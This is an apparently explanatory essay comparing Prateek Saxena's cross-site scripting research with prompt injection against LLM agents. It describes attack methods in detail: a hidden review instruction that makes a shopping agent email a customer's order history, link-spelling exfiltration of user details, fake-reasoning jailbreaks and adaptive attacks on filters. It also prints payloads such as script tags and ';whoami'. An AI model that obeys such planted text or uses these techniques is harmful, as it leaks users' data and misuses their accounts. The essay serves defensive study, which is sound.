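# Prateek Saxena's research on web injection attacks and its lessons for prompt injection

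## How web pages and language models mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Web developers have fought a similar attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), since around 2000. In XSS, an attacker gets a victim's browser to run the attacker's script as part of a trusted web page. Both attacks exploit code/data confusion, in which a program treats text supplied as data as instructions. Prateek Saxena, a computer security researcher, worked on finding and preventing the web version from 2009 to 2015.

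Saxena received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley in 2012, joined the National University of Singapore as an assistant professor the same year, and has been an associate professor there since 2019. The thesis, *Systematic Techniques for Finding and Preventing Script Injection Vulnerabilities*, presents two techniques that together find injection flaws in a page's JavaScript without false alarms. It also examines the mistakes developers make when they clean untrusted text, proposes a way to automate the cleaning correctly, and outlines a defence that doesn't require cleaning. Saxena no longer works mainly on web security and now lists projects on machine-learning security, decentralized systems, privacy and hardware.

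Saxena wrote his papers on injection with co-authors, often including Dawn Song of Berkeley. The dates given here come from *Research Publications*, the list on his site. *Document Structure Integrity* (2009) describes a way to stop untrusted text from altering the structure of a page. Four more papers appeared in 2010. *FLAX* looks for faulty input checks in a page's own scripts. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* presents the design that became Chrome's extension platform. *A Symbolic Execution Framework for JavaScript* describes Kudzu, a tool that computes inputs able to trigger an injection. *The Emperors New APIs* examines the careless use of browser functions that were new at the time.

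Four 2011 papers study sanitizers, functions that remove or encode characters so that a parser reads the text only as data. *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* presents a language for writing and checking sanitizers, and *A Systematic Analysis of XSS Sanitization in Web Application Frameworks* examines what common web frameworks provide. *SCRIPTGARD*, by Saxena, Molnar and Livshits, matches the correct sanitizer to each place in an existing application's pages. *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers* does the same for pages built from templates.

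After his thesis, Saxena's work put more emphasis on containment. *Privilege Separation in HTML5 Applications* (2012) splits a web application so that the parts exposed to attackers have few privileges. *Data-confined HTML5 Applications* (2013) restricts where an application's sensitive data can go, and *A Quantitative Evaluation of Privilege Separation in Web Browser Designs* (2013) measures the benefits of such splitting in browsers. Of the 2015 papers, *AutoCSP* generates policies that tell a browser which scripts it may run, and *The SICILIAN Defense* allows only scripts whose signatures are on an approved list. *Auto-Patching DOM-based XSS At Scale* repairs flawed scripts, and *Web-to-Application Injection Attacks on Android* traces hostile input from web pages into phone apps.

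### A product review that runs as a script

Suppose an online shop prints customers' reviews under each product. An attacker posts a review of a kettle that contains a line of ordinary praise, followed by an opening script tag, some JavaScript commands, and a closing tag. The shop's server saves the review in its database, where it does no harm. Later, another customer who is signed in to the shop opens the kettle's page. The server inserts the review into its product page template and sends the result to the customer's browser as one string of characters.

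That string contains no record of who wrote which part. The browser's parser reads it from start to finish, and in HTML, the language of web pages, the markers that separate text from script are themselves characters in the text. When the parser reaches the opening script tag inside the review, it passes whatever follows to the JavaScript engine, just as it would for a tag the shop's developers wrote.

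The commands then run with the shop's privileges, because browsers grant privileges based on the address a page came from, and this page came from the shop. The attacker's script can read what the page shows and send the shop requests that appear to come from the customer. The attacker could profit just by changing the delivery address and charging an order to the saved card.

In security research, a sink is the point where a program passes text to something that may execute it. Here the sink is the browser's HTML parser. Trusted and untrusted text can also be combined in the browser instead of on the server, such as when a page's own script copies part of the page's web address into the page. An attacker can control that part by getting the victim to click a crafted link. This variant is called DOM-based XSS.

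In a dissertation on code injection, Martin Johns traces such flaws to the habit of assembling code out of strings. A string holds only characters, so once a server pastes a review into a page template, the result doesn't record that the template was code and the review was data. Johns proposes a separate datatype for assembling code and proves that it keeps code and data apart.

### The same review in a prompt

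The customer might also use a shopping assistant, an agent that can open product pages, look up the customer's past orders and send email. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The attacker's review no longer needs a script tag. It can follow the line of praise with a plain English sentence asking any AI assistant that reads the page to email the customer's order history to a certain address.

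The customer asks whether the kettle is any good. The assistant's software fetches the page and builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, followed by the customer's question and the text of the page, including the review. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it works with) and produces a continuation, which any part of the sequence can affect. If the attack works, the model outputs a call to the email tool, with the attacker's address and the order history filled in. Because the call is well formed, the surrounding program sends the email from the customer's account. The customer may also get a good answer about the kettle and notice nothing.

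This is indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text is in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In direct prompt injection, as *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines it, the attacker enters the malicious prompt personally, for instance by typing it into the shop's support chatbot to get a discount. Indirect injection is closer to the XSS example because the victim is a third person who only asked about a kettle. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, which is cited in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of prompt injection.

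Attacks like this have worked on real products. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, reports one from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude chatbot to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had already guarded against hostile pages that tell the model to put private data into a web address and visit it. Claude's browsing tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Paul's site used such links. It claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical directory, one letter per link, so the sequence of links Claude opened spelled out the user's details. Anthropic fixed this by barring the tool from following links on fetched pages.

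In another of Willison's cases, Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that a user later gave to Microsoft's Copilot for Word as source material. Copilot could treat them as part of the user's request, alter the draft, and copy the hidden instructions into it, so the new document could spread them too. The Samy worm had spread the same way across the social network MySpace in 2005, with a script that copied itself into the profile of each user who viewed an infected one.

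### Where the likeness holds and where it weakens

| | Cross-site scripting | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the hostile text | A customer who posts a review | A customer who posts a review |
| Where trusted and untrusted text are joined | In the page that the shop's server assembles | In the prompt that the assistant's software assembles |
| What interprets the result | The browser's HTML parser and JavaScript engine | The language model |
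| Whose powers the attacker abuses | The shop's, within the victim's signed-in session | The customer's, through the assistant's tools |

Web pages and prompts are less alike in how they are interpreted. HTML has a published grammar, so anyone can work out which characters in a page a browser will run as script, and the browser will run them each time. Prompts have no grammar that determines which sentences count as instructions.

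Developers tag each passage of a prompt to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model's own earlier reasoning. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how much these tags affect models. According to Willison's summary, they found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tag. In one of their examples, a user asks for help making an illegal drug and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then adds a few lines, in the clipped style of a model's private reasoning, saying that policy allows such help if the user is wearing green. Models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b can mistake those lines for their own reasoning and override their training. An HTML parser can't be fooled this way because it doesn't take writing style into account.

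Unlike web injection, prompt injection also depends partly on chance. A sentence in a review may work on one model and fail on another, and recent models resist such attacks well. Willison reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running newer models in a mode that screens the agent's actions, and those all failed too.

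The kettle review, in the crude form above, would probably fail against a leading model today. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because thousands of failed attacks do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. That seems right, and the web comparison helps explain why. A shop that replaces every angle bracket in a review with the code for displaying one can show from the grammar of HTML that no review printed as ordinary page text will open a script tag. The developer of the shopping assistant instead has a count of failed attacks, which is good evidence about the attacks people have tried but weaker evidence about those they haven't.

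### SQL injection and the history of the comparison

The standard example of a fix for code/data confusion is the prepared statement, which databases use against SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries, and an attacker can type a quotation mark to end the text early and add commands after it. With a prepared statement, the program first sends the query with placeholders for the visitor's text. The database parses the query before it receives the text as a value, so the text cannot change the query's structure.

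In *Defending Against Web Application Attacks*, Mitropoulos, Louridas and colleagues treat SQL injection and XSS as one kind of flaw, in which an application accepts data of uncertain origin and ends up executing it. They note that these attacks stayed at the top of security bulletins' lists despite numerous countermeasures. Even when a defense is sound, developers can easily make mistakes if they must remember to apply it at every query.

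The wiki entry *Prompt Injection* credits Willison with coining the term in 2022, and he took the name from SQL injection. In September of that year, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and XSS but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. The blog post *Prompt Injection* (2025) goes further, arguing that the problem may be unsolvable because prompts have no equivalent of the prepared statement.

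*StruQ* (2024), by Chen, Piet and colleagues, openly borrows the idea of prepared statements. It sends the developer's instructions and the untrusted data to the model through two separate channels, and trains the model to follow only the instructions. This doesn't provide the same guarantee as a prepared statement. A database finishes parsing the query before the visitor's text arrives, but in StruQ the model still reads both channels together, so the separation depends on how well the training works.

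By 2026, researchers were describing prompt injection in the vocabulary of web security. *LLM agents security duality* treats prompt injection as essentially a blurring of the boundary between data and instructions, which is close to what Johns wrote about strings. *Prismata* (2026) uses the web term "cross-site" in its subtitle, *Confining Cross-Site Prompt Injection in Web Agents*. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its ranking of web application risks, now works on language models too. One of its researchers, Ariel Fogel, told a London security conference in June that prompt injection remains an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

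Saxena is not among the people who drew the comparison. As of July 2026, *Research Publications* listed no paper on prompt injection or agents, and no talk or interview by him on either subject has been found. The nearest recent work from the KISP Lab, his group in Singapore, is *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), on how to tell whether one model derives from another.

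## Searching for inputs that trigger an injection

Kudzu looks for DOM-based XSS by calculating, from a page's own JavaScript, what text an attacker would have to supply. Saxena, Akhawe and colleagues (2010) presented it in *A Symbolic Execution Framework for JavaScript* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs to learn which inputs make the program take each path.

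Suppose a script acts only on text that begins with a certain four-character code. A tester typing random keyboard characters would need about 81 million tries, on average, to hit it. Symbolic execution avoids this guessing by using the code written in the script.

### How Kudzu explores a page

In the slides for the talk *WebBlaze*, Song divides a web application's input into events and values. Events are user actions, such as clicking a button. Values are the strings a page takes in, including typed text, the web address and messages from other windows. Kudzu explores the two separately. One component works through the page's buttons and fields, because some code runs only after a particular click. The rest of the system searches for values.

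The search starts with an ordinary run of the page, which a modified JavaScript engine records as a list of simple operations. Kudzu then picks out each branch where the outcome depended on the input. Together, the conditions at those branches form the path condition, which every input that takes the same path satisfies. Kudzu reverses one of these conditions and passes the new set to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. If the solver finds an input, Kudzu runs the page on it, records the new path and repeats the process.

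When a path brings untrusted text to a sink, Kudzu adds a condition on the text that arrives there. It now needs an input x such that

P(x) ∧ s(x) ∈ A

Here P(x) is the path condition, s(x) is the string that reaches the sink when the input is x, and A is a set of attack strings. The input must pass every check along the path and still reach the sink as an attack string. A depends on the sink, because an HTML parser runs code only if the string contains markup, while JavaScript's `eval` function runs code directly. If the solver finds a suitable x, Kudzu tries it in the page to see whether the attack works.

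### Why JavaScript needed a new solver

Earlier in 2010, *FLAX*, by Saxena, Hanna and colleagues, had avoided symbolic execution because the string solvers of the time couldn't handle real JavaScript. JavaScript has more than 50 string and array operations, and scripts use the same ones to parse input and to validate it. One script they found validated its input by running three search-and-replace steps in a row and comparing the result with a fixed string. A solver has to reason about replacement, pattern matching, concatenation and equality together, over several strings of unknown length. Song points out that PHP server code is easier in this respect because its input arrives already parsed.

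The Kudzu team therefore wrote their own solver, Kaluza. It handles the operations that scripts commonly use:

- looking up a character, taking a substring, joining and splitting strings
- searching, matching and replacing, including with regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings)
- measuring length, converting text to numbers, and encoding or decoding web addresses

Kaluza first translates these into a smaller core language. It turns each regular expression into a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the strings matching the pattern. It then works out how the unknown strings fit together and chooses lengths for them that satisfy all the conditions. Once the lengths are fixed, it can encode each character as a few bits and pass the problem to an existing type of solver that works on bits.

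### A four-line example

This script displays a message taken from the web address:

```
var x = decodeURIComponent(location.hash.slice(1));
if (x.substring(0, 4) === "msg:") {
  document.write(x.substring(4));
}
```

The first line copies the attacker-controlled text after the # sign in the address. The second checks for a prefix. The third writes the rest into the page using `document.write`, which is the sink.

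If the first run has x = "hello", the check fails and the script writes nothing. Kudzu records the condition that the first four characters of x are not "msg:". It then reverses that condition, and the solver returns "msg:", which passes the check. The second run reaches the sink, but with an empty string.

Now the attack condition comes in. Let A be the strings that consist of an opening script tag, some commands and a closing tag. The solver splits x into two parts, of which the first must be "msg:" and the second must belong to A. One member of A is `<script>alert(1)</script>`, 25 characters long, which opens a harmless message box. So x can have 29 characters:

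`msg:<script>alert(1)</script>`

Kudzu loads the page with this text after the # sign, and the box appears.

A developer might try to fix the script by deleting `<script>` from the text before writing it. JavaScript's `replace`, given a plain string to look for, deletes only the first occurrence. If s(x) models this behavior, the solver can find an input that contains the opening tag twice. If the developer instead makes the script stop whenever x contains the character `<`, that path has no solution, because the path condition rules out a character that every string in A contains.

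Song's slides apply the same kind of reasoning to a real case involving two programs. Wikipedia accepted any upload beginning "GIF8" as an image. Internet Explorer 7 recognised only "GIF87" and "GIF89", and could treat a file that began with neither as a web page if it contained a script tag. A file that began "GIF88" and continued with a script therefore passed Wikipedia's check, and the script ran in the browser.

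### What Kudzu and FLAX found

Song reports that Kudzu found 11 vulnerabilities across 18 live applications, most of them gadgets that people could add to their Google home page. Nine were in applications where FLAX had already found flaws. The other two, in the address-book site Plaxo and a to-do list gadget, were new. Kudzu raises no false alarms because it reports a flaw only after an attack has worked in the page.

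FLAX is simpler than Kudzu. It runs the application on a harmless input and uses taint tracking to see which characters end up in a sink. Taint tracking labels untrusted data and carries the label along as the program copies it. FLAX then extracts the part of the program that handles those characters, typically about a thousandth of the recorded run, and tests it with many variations on known attacks suited to that sink. Saxena and colleagues tried this on 40 applications and saw untrusted text reach a sink in 18, the same 18 that Kudzu later examined. Taint tracking alone would have raised 430 alarms, one for each flow into a sink. FLAX reported 11 flaws, all real, including one in a Facebook library that the company patched within six hours. But a person had to click through each application first, and FLAX tests only inputs that follow the same path as the sample. That may be why it missed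 the two new flaws Kudzu found. Kudzu reported nothing in a petrol-price gadget where FLAX had found a flaw.

Kudzu can show that a page is vulnerable by producing an attack, but the page may still have a flaw when Kudzu finds nothing. Kaluza searches only for strings up to a maximum length, so it can miss an attack that needs a longer one. The number of paths through the code also grows exponentially with the number of checks. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks in a row allow more than a billion paths, and a tool can try only a small share of them, so Kudzu may never reach the path with the flaw.

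### The code around a language model

Much of a shopping assistant is ordinary code, which symbolic execution can still analyse. This code has to read the model's reply, work out which tool to call and check the call before making it. The analysis can treat the model's reply as the unknown x and assume that it could be anything.

The developer might let the assistant send email only to addresses containing "shop.example". A solver looking for an address that passes this check but belongs to someone else could return "eve@notshop.example". FLAX uses a very similar mistake as its running example, a check for the word "example" that lets through messages from "evilexample.com". Finding the flaw doesn't require knowing how the model works, and fixing it protects the customer from a redirected email however the attacker fooled the model.

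The method does not work inside the model. A script's branches show which inputs it handles differently, but a language model puts nearly every prompt of a given length through the same long series of multiplications and additions. There are hardly any branches to record, so the path condition barely constrains the input. And s(x) becomes a formula with billions of numerical weights, far too large for a solver to work backwards through.

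Prompts also lack the set A, because they have no grammar to define it. An injection need not look like an instruction. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The file contains the payee and the amount, so text that changes where the money goes can pass for ordinary data.

Testers can still define success exactly if they look at what the agent did. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, has more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's goal. After each run, it inspects the simulated world to see, for instance, whether the agent sent the email or moved the money (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). This resembles Kudzu's last step, trying the attack in the page. But testers lack Kudzu's way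 of calculating the input beforehand, so they search by trial and optimisation and report how often attacks succeed.

### Measured success rates

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with working email, chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They planted 169 injections in places an agent reads. Each had one of five goals, such as leaking a summary of the user's inbox, switching off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers checked for any trace an attack should have left, such as a sent email or a transaction. They ran the test with five models, all since superseded.

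| Where the injection was (number of cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorial posts on the web (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
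| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

An ordinary flaw in OpenClaw's code helps explain the top row. Zhao and colleagues inspected the code and found that it labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as "user", although it labelled tool results correctly. The models therefore received a stranger's message marked as a request from the user. For Claude Opus 4.6, group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks, so most of its failures stem at least partly from this flaw. A tool in the style of FLAX could in principle find the flaw by following a stranger's message to the place where the program labels it.

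The remaining figures depend more on the model, and they are rough. Four repository links are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers list the lack of repeated runs and confidence intervals as a weakness. The totals also depend on the mix of cases, and every model would have scored worse with more chat messages and fewer web tutorials.

Another problem with testing on fixed attacks is that a defence can do well by recognising those particular attacks. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on AgentDojo's standard attack and on attacks adapted to each defence. PIGuard, a filter trained to spot injections, stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Defences that restrict what an agent may do, whatever text it has read, generally held up better.

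These numbers come mostly from small or older models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. The attacks' success also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user let the content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list.

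Researchers had learned the same lesson from image recognition. Ma and colleagues recount that a 2020 study broke thirteen defences even though their creators had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Kudzu largely avoids this problem because its own attacks are adaptive. It derives each one from the checks in the page, so a new check becomes another condition to solve.

Newer models do much better than those in either benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers with 15 attempts had a success rate of 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Robustness to indirect injection also improved in the later Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*,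 a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the scenarios were independent random samples of the attacks an agent will meet, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't sample at random, and one attacker can plant a single text where thousands of assistants will read it. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* describes testing the company's browser agent against an internal attacker that adapts, which is better evidence than a fixed list of attacks would be.

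## Cleaning untrusted text to fit the place where it is used

Once developers know that untrusted text reaches a sink, they usually repair the flaw with a sanitizer. The right sanitizer depends on where in the page the text will appear. Suppose the kettle shop lets reviewers link to their own websites. Encoding angle brackets and quotation marks makes the words of a review safe, but it leaves the address `javascript:alert(1)` unchanged, because the address contains neither, and it runs as a script when another customer clicks the link. A link address needs a sanitizer that also checks how the address begins. A text's parsing context is the state of the browser's parser when it reaches that text, and each context has its own dangerous characters.

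ScriptGard, which Saxena worked on in 2011 during an internship at Microsoft Research, finds and corrects sanitizers that don't fit their context. Saxena and colleagues studied a widely used web application with over 400,000 lines of code. They found that developers had applied the wrong sanitizers or applied them in the wrong order. As far as they could tell, the sanitizers themselves all worked correctly.

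### Correct sanitizers in the wrong place

Context-mismatched sanitization means applying a sanitizer made for a different context than the one where the text is used. The ScriptGard paper illustrates it with a short program that puts a user's link into a page. One branch decides whether the user's text becomes the whole link address or a value inside a JavaScript call. Another branch, elsewhere in the code, decides whether the server writes the link into the page directly or sends a script that writes it. The same text can end up in any of four contexts, so developers can't know which sanitizer is right when the text arrives. By the final write, the user's text is already mixed with the developers' own code, and encoding the whole string would break the page.

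Inconsistent multiple sanitization means combining sanitizers in a way that doesn't fit the context, often by applying the right ones in the wrong order. It can happen when one context sits inside another, as in this line of script:

```
document.write('<a href="LINK">My site</a>');
```

The server replaces LINK with the user's text, which the browser then parses twice. The JavaScript parser reads it as part of a string, and after `document.write` has run, the HTML parser reads it as part of a link address. The text could be an attack such as `" onclick="alert(1)`, so it needs an encoder for each parser. The JavaScript encoder turns a double quote into `\u0022`, and the HTML encoder turns it into `&quot;`.

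| | JavaScript encoding first, HTML second | HTML encoding first, JavaScript second |
|---|---|---|
| What the server sends | `\u0022 onclick=\u0022alert(1)` | `&quot; onclick=&quot;alert(1)` |
| After the JavaScript parser decodes it | `" onclick="alert(1)` | `&quot; onclick=&quot;alert(1)` |
| What the HTML parser makes of it | The first quote closes the address, and `onclick` becomes a command that runs on a click | The whole text is one strange but harmless address |

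In the unsafe order, the JavaScript encoder runs first and replaces the quote with characters that have no special meaning in HTML, so the HTML encoder leaves them unchanged. The browser then turns them back into a quote just before the HTML parser reads the text. Developers have to encode for the inner context first and the outer one last, because the browser removes the outer encoding first.

### Locking text into its context

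Saxena and colleagues model the browser as a set of linked grammars. HTML, JavaScript strings, web addresses and style rules each have a sub-grammar, and transition rules lead from one to another. An opening script tag, for instance, takes the parser from HTML into JavaScript. The context C of a piece of text is the sequence of transitions the parser has made on the way to it. A map ψ then gives the sanitizers for each context:

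ψ(C) = (f₁, f₂, …, fₘ)

The map is correct if text that has passed through f₁ to fₘ can never make the parser leave C. The paper's theorem is that if a program applies ψ(C) to the untrusted text it writes in context C, that text cannot move the browser into any other context. For example, a review printed as ordinary page text stays ordinary page text, whatever the attacker typed.

The proof is short because the definition of a correct map already contains most of the result. The proof's conditions are harder to meet. Security experts have to write the map and get the sanitizers right, and the model has to match real browsers closely enough. The program also has to determine C every time it writes untrusted text, which ScriptGard automates.

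ScriptGard does most of its analysis in a training phase before deployment. It runs the application on test inputs, tracks which text comes from trusted sources, and passes each finished page to a browser parser, which identifies the context of every untrusted piece of text. ScriptGard looks up the sanitizers for that context and compares them with the ones the program applied. If they differ, it caches the path the program took and the correct sequence of sanitizers.

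After deployment, a lightweight detector checks whether the program takes one of the stored paths. When it does, ScriptGard sanitizes an untouched copy of the user's text correctly and writes the result in place of the program's version. Developers don't have to change their source code, and users don't need a new browser. If a request takes a path that never came up in training, the site's owner can have the server rerun the request with every check switched on, which is safe but slow, or let it through and log it for later, which is faster but leaves the request unprotected.

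ScriptGard examined 25,209 paths that used sanitizers across 53 pages of the application and found mismatched sanitization of possibly untrusted text on 1,207 paths (4.7%). The application used more than one sanitizer on 3,245 paths and combined them inconsistently on 285 of those. On 273 of the 285, the developers had applied the JavaScript sanitizer first and the HTML sanitizer second, the unsafe order shown above.

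Many of these errors may not be exploitable. The team closely examined a small fraction of the cases and found none that gave an attacker extra privileges, partly because ScriptGard flags any text it can't prove safe.

Running every check on every request would be far too slow. One page that normally took 0.53 seconds took 92.73 seconds with every check running. With the training done beforehand, average response times on 19 other pages changed by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from noise. Those pages weren't in the training set, so the result mostly reflects the time spent watching for stored paths.

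The same year, *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers*, by Samuel, Saxena and Song, moved the choice of sanitizer to the compiler, the program that turns page templates into runnable code. Their compiler gives each piece of text a label called a type qualifier. The label on the developers' fixed text records the contexts in which that text begins and ends. For example, `<a href="` begins in ordinary page text and ends in a link address. Untrusted text is initially labelled unsafe, and the compiler blocks templates from printing it without a sanitizer that fits the context. The compiler checks every path through a template, so unlike ScriptGard it doesn't depend on test inputs. The team built this into Google's Closure Templates, which Gmail and Google Docs used. In 1,035 existing templates, it protected all 1,348 places that printed untrusted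 text, whereas applying the same HTML encoder everywhere would have protected 72% of them. Browsers took between 3% and 9.6% longer to run the templates.

### Cleaning text on its way into a prompt

Developers also build prompts from templates with slots for untrusted text, sometimes using software made for web pages. One example is Handlebars, the default format for prompts in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, whose ordinary slots encode HTML characters automatically. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether this encoding protects a prompt, using 5,760 trials on four models. Most of the injections imitated the markers that separate the developer's text from the user's.

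GPT-4o mini performed the attacker's task instead of its own in 68% of trials without HTML encoding and 54% with it. The improvement came from injections whose markers use angle brackets, which HTML encoding rewrites. Injections whose markers use colons or Markdown headings worked about as well as before. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always obeyed a plain sentence with no markers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost all injections, with or without encoding. Encoding helped to protect only the markers, which are the one part of a prompt with something like a grammar.

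ScriptGard's model depends on transition rules between contexts, and English has none that take a reader from data into instructions. A prompt therefore has no contexts for ψ to map and no dangerous characters for a sanitizer to encode. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the same point about SQL in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, where they note that a prepared statement works because the database's parser separates code from data. Removing every instruction from untrusted text could also discard useful content, such as a kettle review's advice to "descale it before first use", which the customer may well want the assistant to pass on.

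Encoding the whole review wouldn't help either. When a browser decodes `&quot;` inside a link address, it treats the resulting quotation mark as part of the address, not as the end of it. A language model has no comparable step, so if it can understand an encoded review well enough to summarise it, it can also understand an instruction in it.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a well-known version of this argument, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warned that security professionals who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences. Unlike a database, a language model handles instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers who train it to favour instructions over data, or who mark the data for it, are trying to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have, so they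 may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can normally fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model. They should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, limit the damage with ordinary code, and avoid using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. David C bases this warning on the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases without protecting them.

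McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, largely agrees. McHugh's team was among the first to report the flaw, in 2022, and called it "command injection". McHugh still finds the comparison with SQL useful for describing attacks but a poor guide to stopping them.

The argument about guarantees is convincing, even though recent models resist most attacks without one. But the comparison with SQL makes web injection look easier to prevent than it was. XSS has no single fix as simple as the prepared statement, and the developers of a large commercial application chose the wrong sanitizer on about one path in twenty. ScriptGard could still work out the correct sanitizer for each of those paths from the page, whereas a slot in a prompt has no correct sanitizer.

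### Filters that look for injected text

Developers can still try to recognise and remove hostile text, but a list of forbidden phrases won't help much. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *SoK* that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token texts, and an attacker needs only one that works and isn't on the list.

A language model makes a better filter because it can recognise an attack in unfamiliar words. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model to check a piece of data for injections and copy out any it finds. Ordinary code then deletes the matching text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and passes the rest to the agent. Dawn Song, Saxena's co-author on the template work, also co-wrote this paper.

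On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces, attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.5% of the time. None succeeded when GPT-4.1 was also used as the filter, and GPT-4o and o4-mini let through less than 0.5%. Evidently, a model that obeys an injection while doing a task can spot the same injection when asked to look for one. With o4-mini as the filter, the agent also finished its users' tasks in 76% of attacked cases, up from 64% without a filter. Weaker models did worse, and GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions.

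Another filter, the "tool-output firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), shows a model the user's request and tells it to remove any injected instruction unrelated to that request. Relevance is hard to judge when the request is open-ended. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that lets a model obey whatever instructions the text contains. The filter then uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word affected the output, to find the words to remove.

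These results are strong, but they aren't guarantees of the kind ψ provides. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against attacks tuned to evade it, and only 0.34% succeeded. But those attacks were weak even against an undefended agent, where they worked 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks tuned without the filter. A better search might have found more effective attacks. Narisetty and colleagues recount how adaptive attackers beat most of twelve published defences over 90% of the time.

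A filter also deletes text, while a web encoder keeps it readable. If a reviewer warns other customers about a hidden instruction by quoting it, the filter may remove the warning. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean data. That error rate seems acceptable for an extra layer of protection, as long as the developer still treats filtered text as untrusted.

### Cleaning the model's reply

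Context-sensitive sanitization applies much better to text leaving the model than to text entering it, because the output often goes to a browser, a database or a command line, all of which have grammars. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine eight classic web attacks that can pass through a language model. They find that the model usually carries the attack to an existing kind of flaw rather than creating a new one.

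In one of their examples, Johann Rehberger sent DeepSeek's chatbot a message in Base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked it to return only the decoded text. The reply was HTML containing a script that could read the user's login token, and the chat page ran the script. A filter searching the user's message for script tags would have found none. The page could have prevented the attack by encoding the reply for HTML just before displaying it, and this would work however the attacker got the model to write the script.

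The same applies to other sinks. Researchers at Snyk Labs found that a tool for running Amazon cloud commands built them unsafely from text supplied by a coding assistant. An attacker could hide a note in a code repository telling the assistant to add `;whoami` to every command. A semicolon separates commands on a command line, so the tool would also run `whoami`. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends HTML encoding and command sanitization for model output. It gives the example of a bank's chatbot that passes an attacker's script to the customer's browser.

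Encoding works when developers write the structure and the model fills a slot in it. If the model writes an entire SQL query, there is no slot to protect, so prepared statements aren't enough. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest giving the model a read-only database account, limiting which tables it can access, and parsing each query to reject destructive ones.

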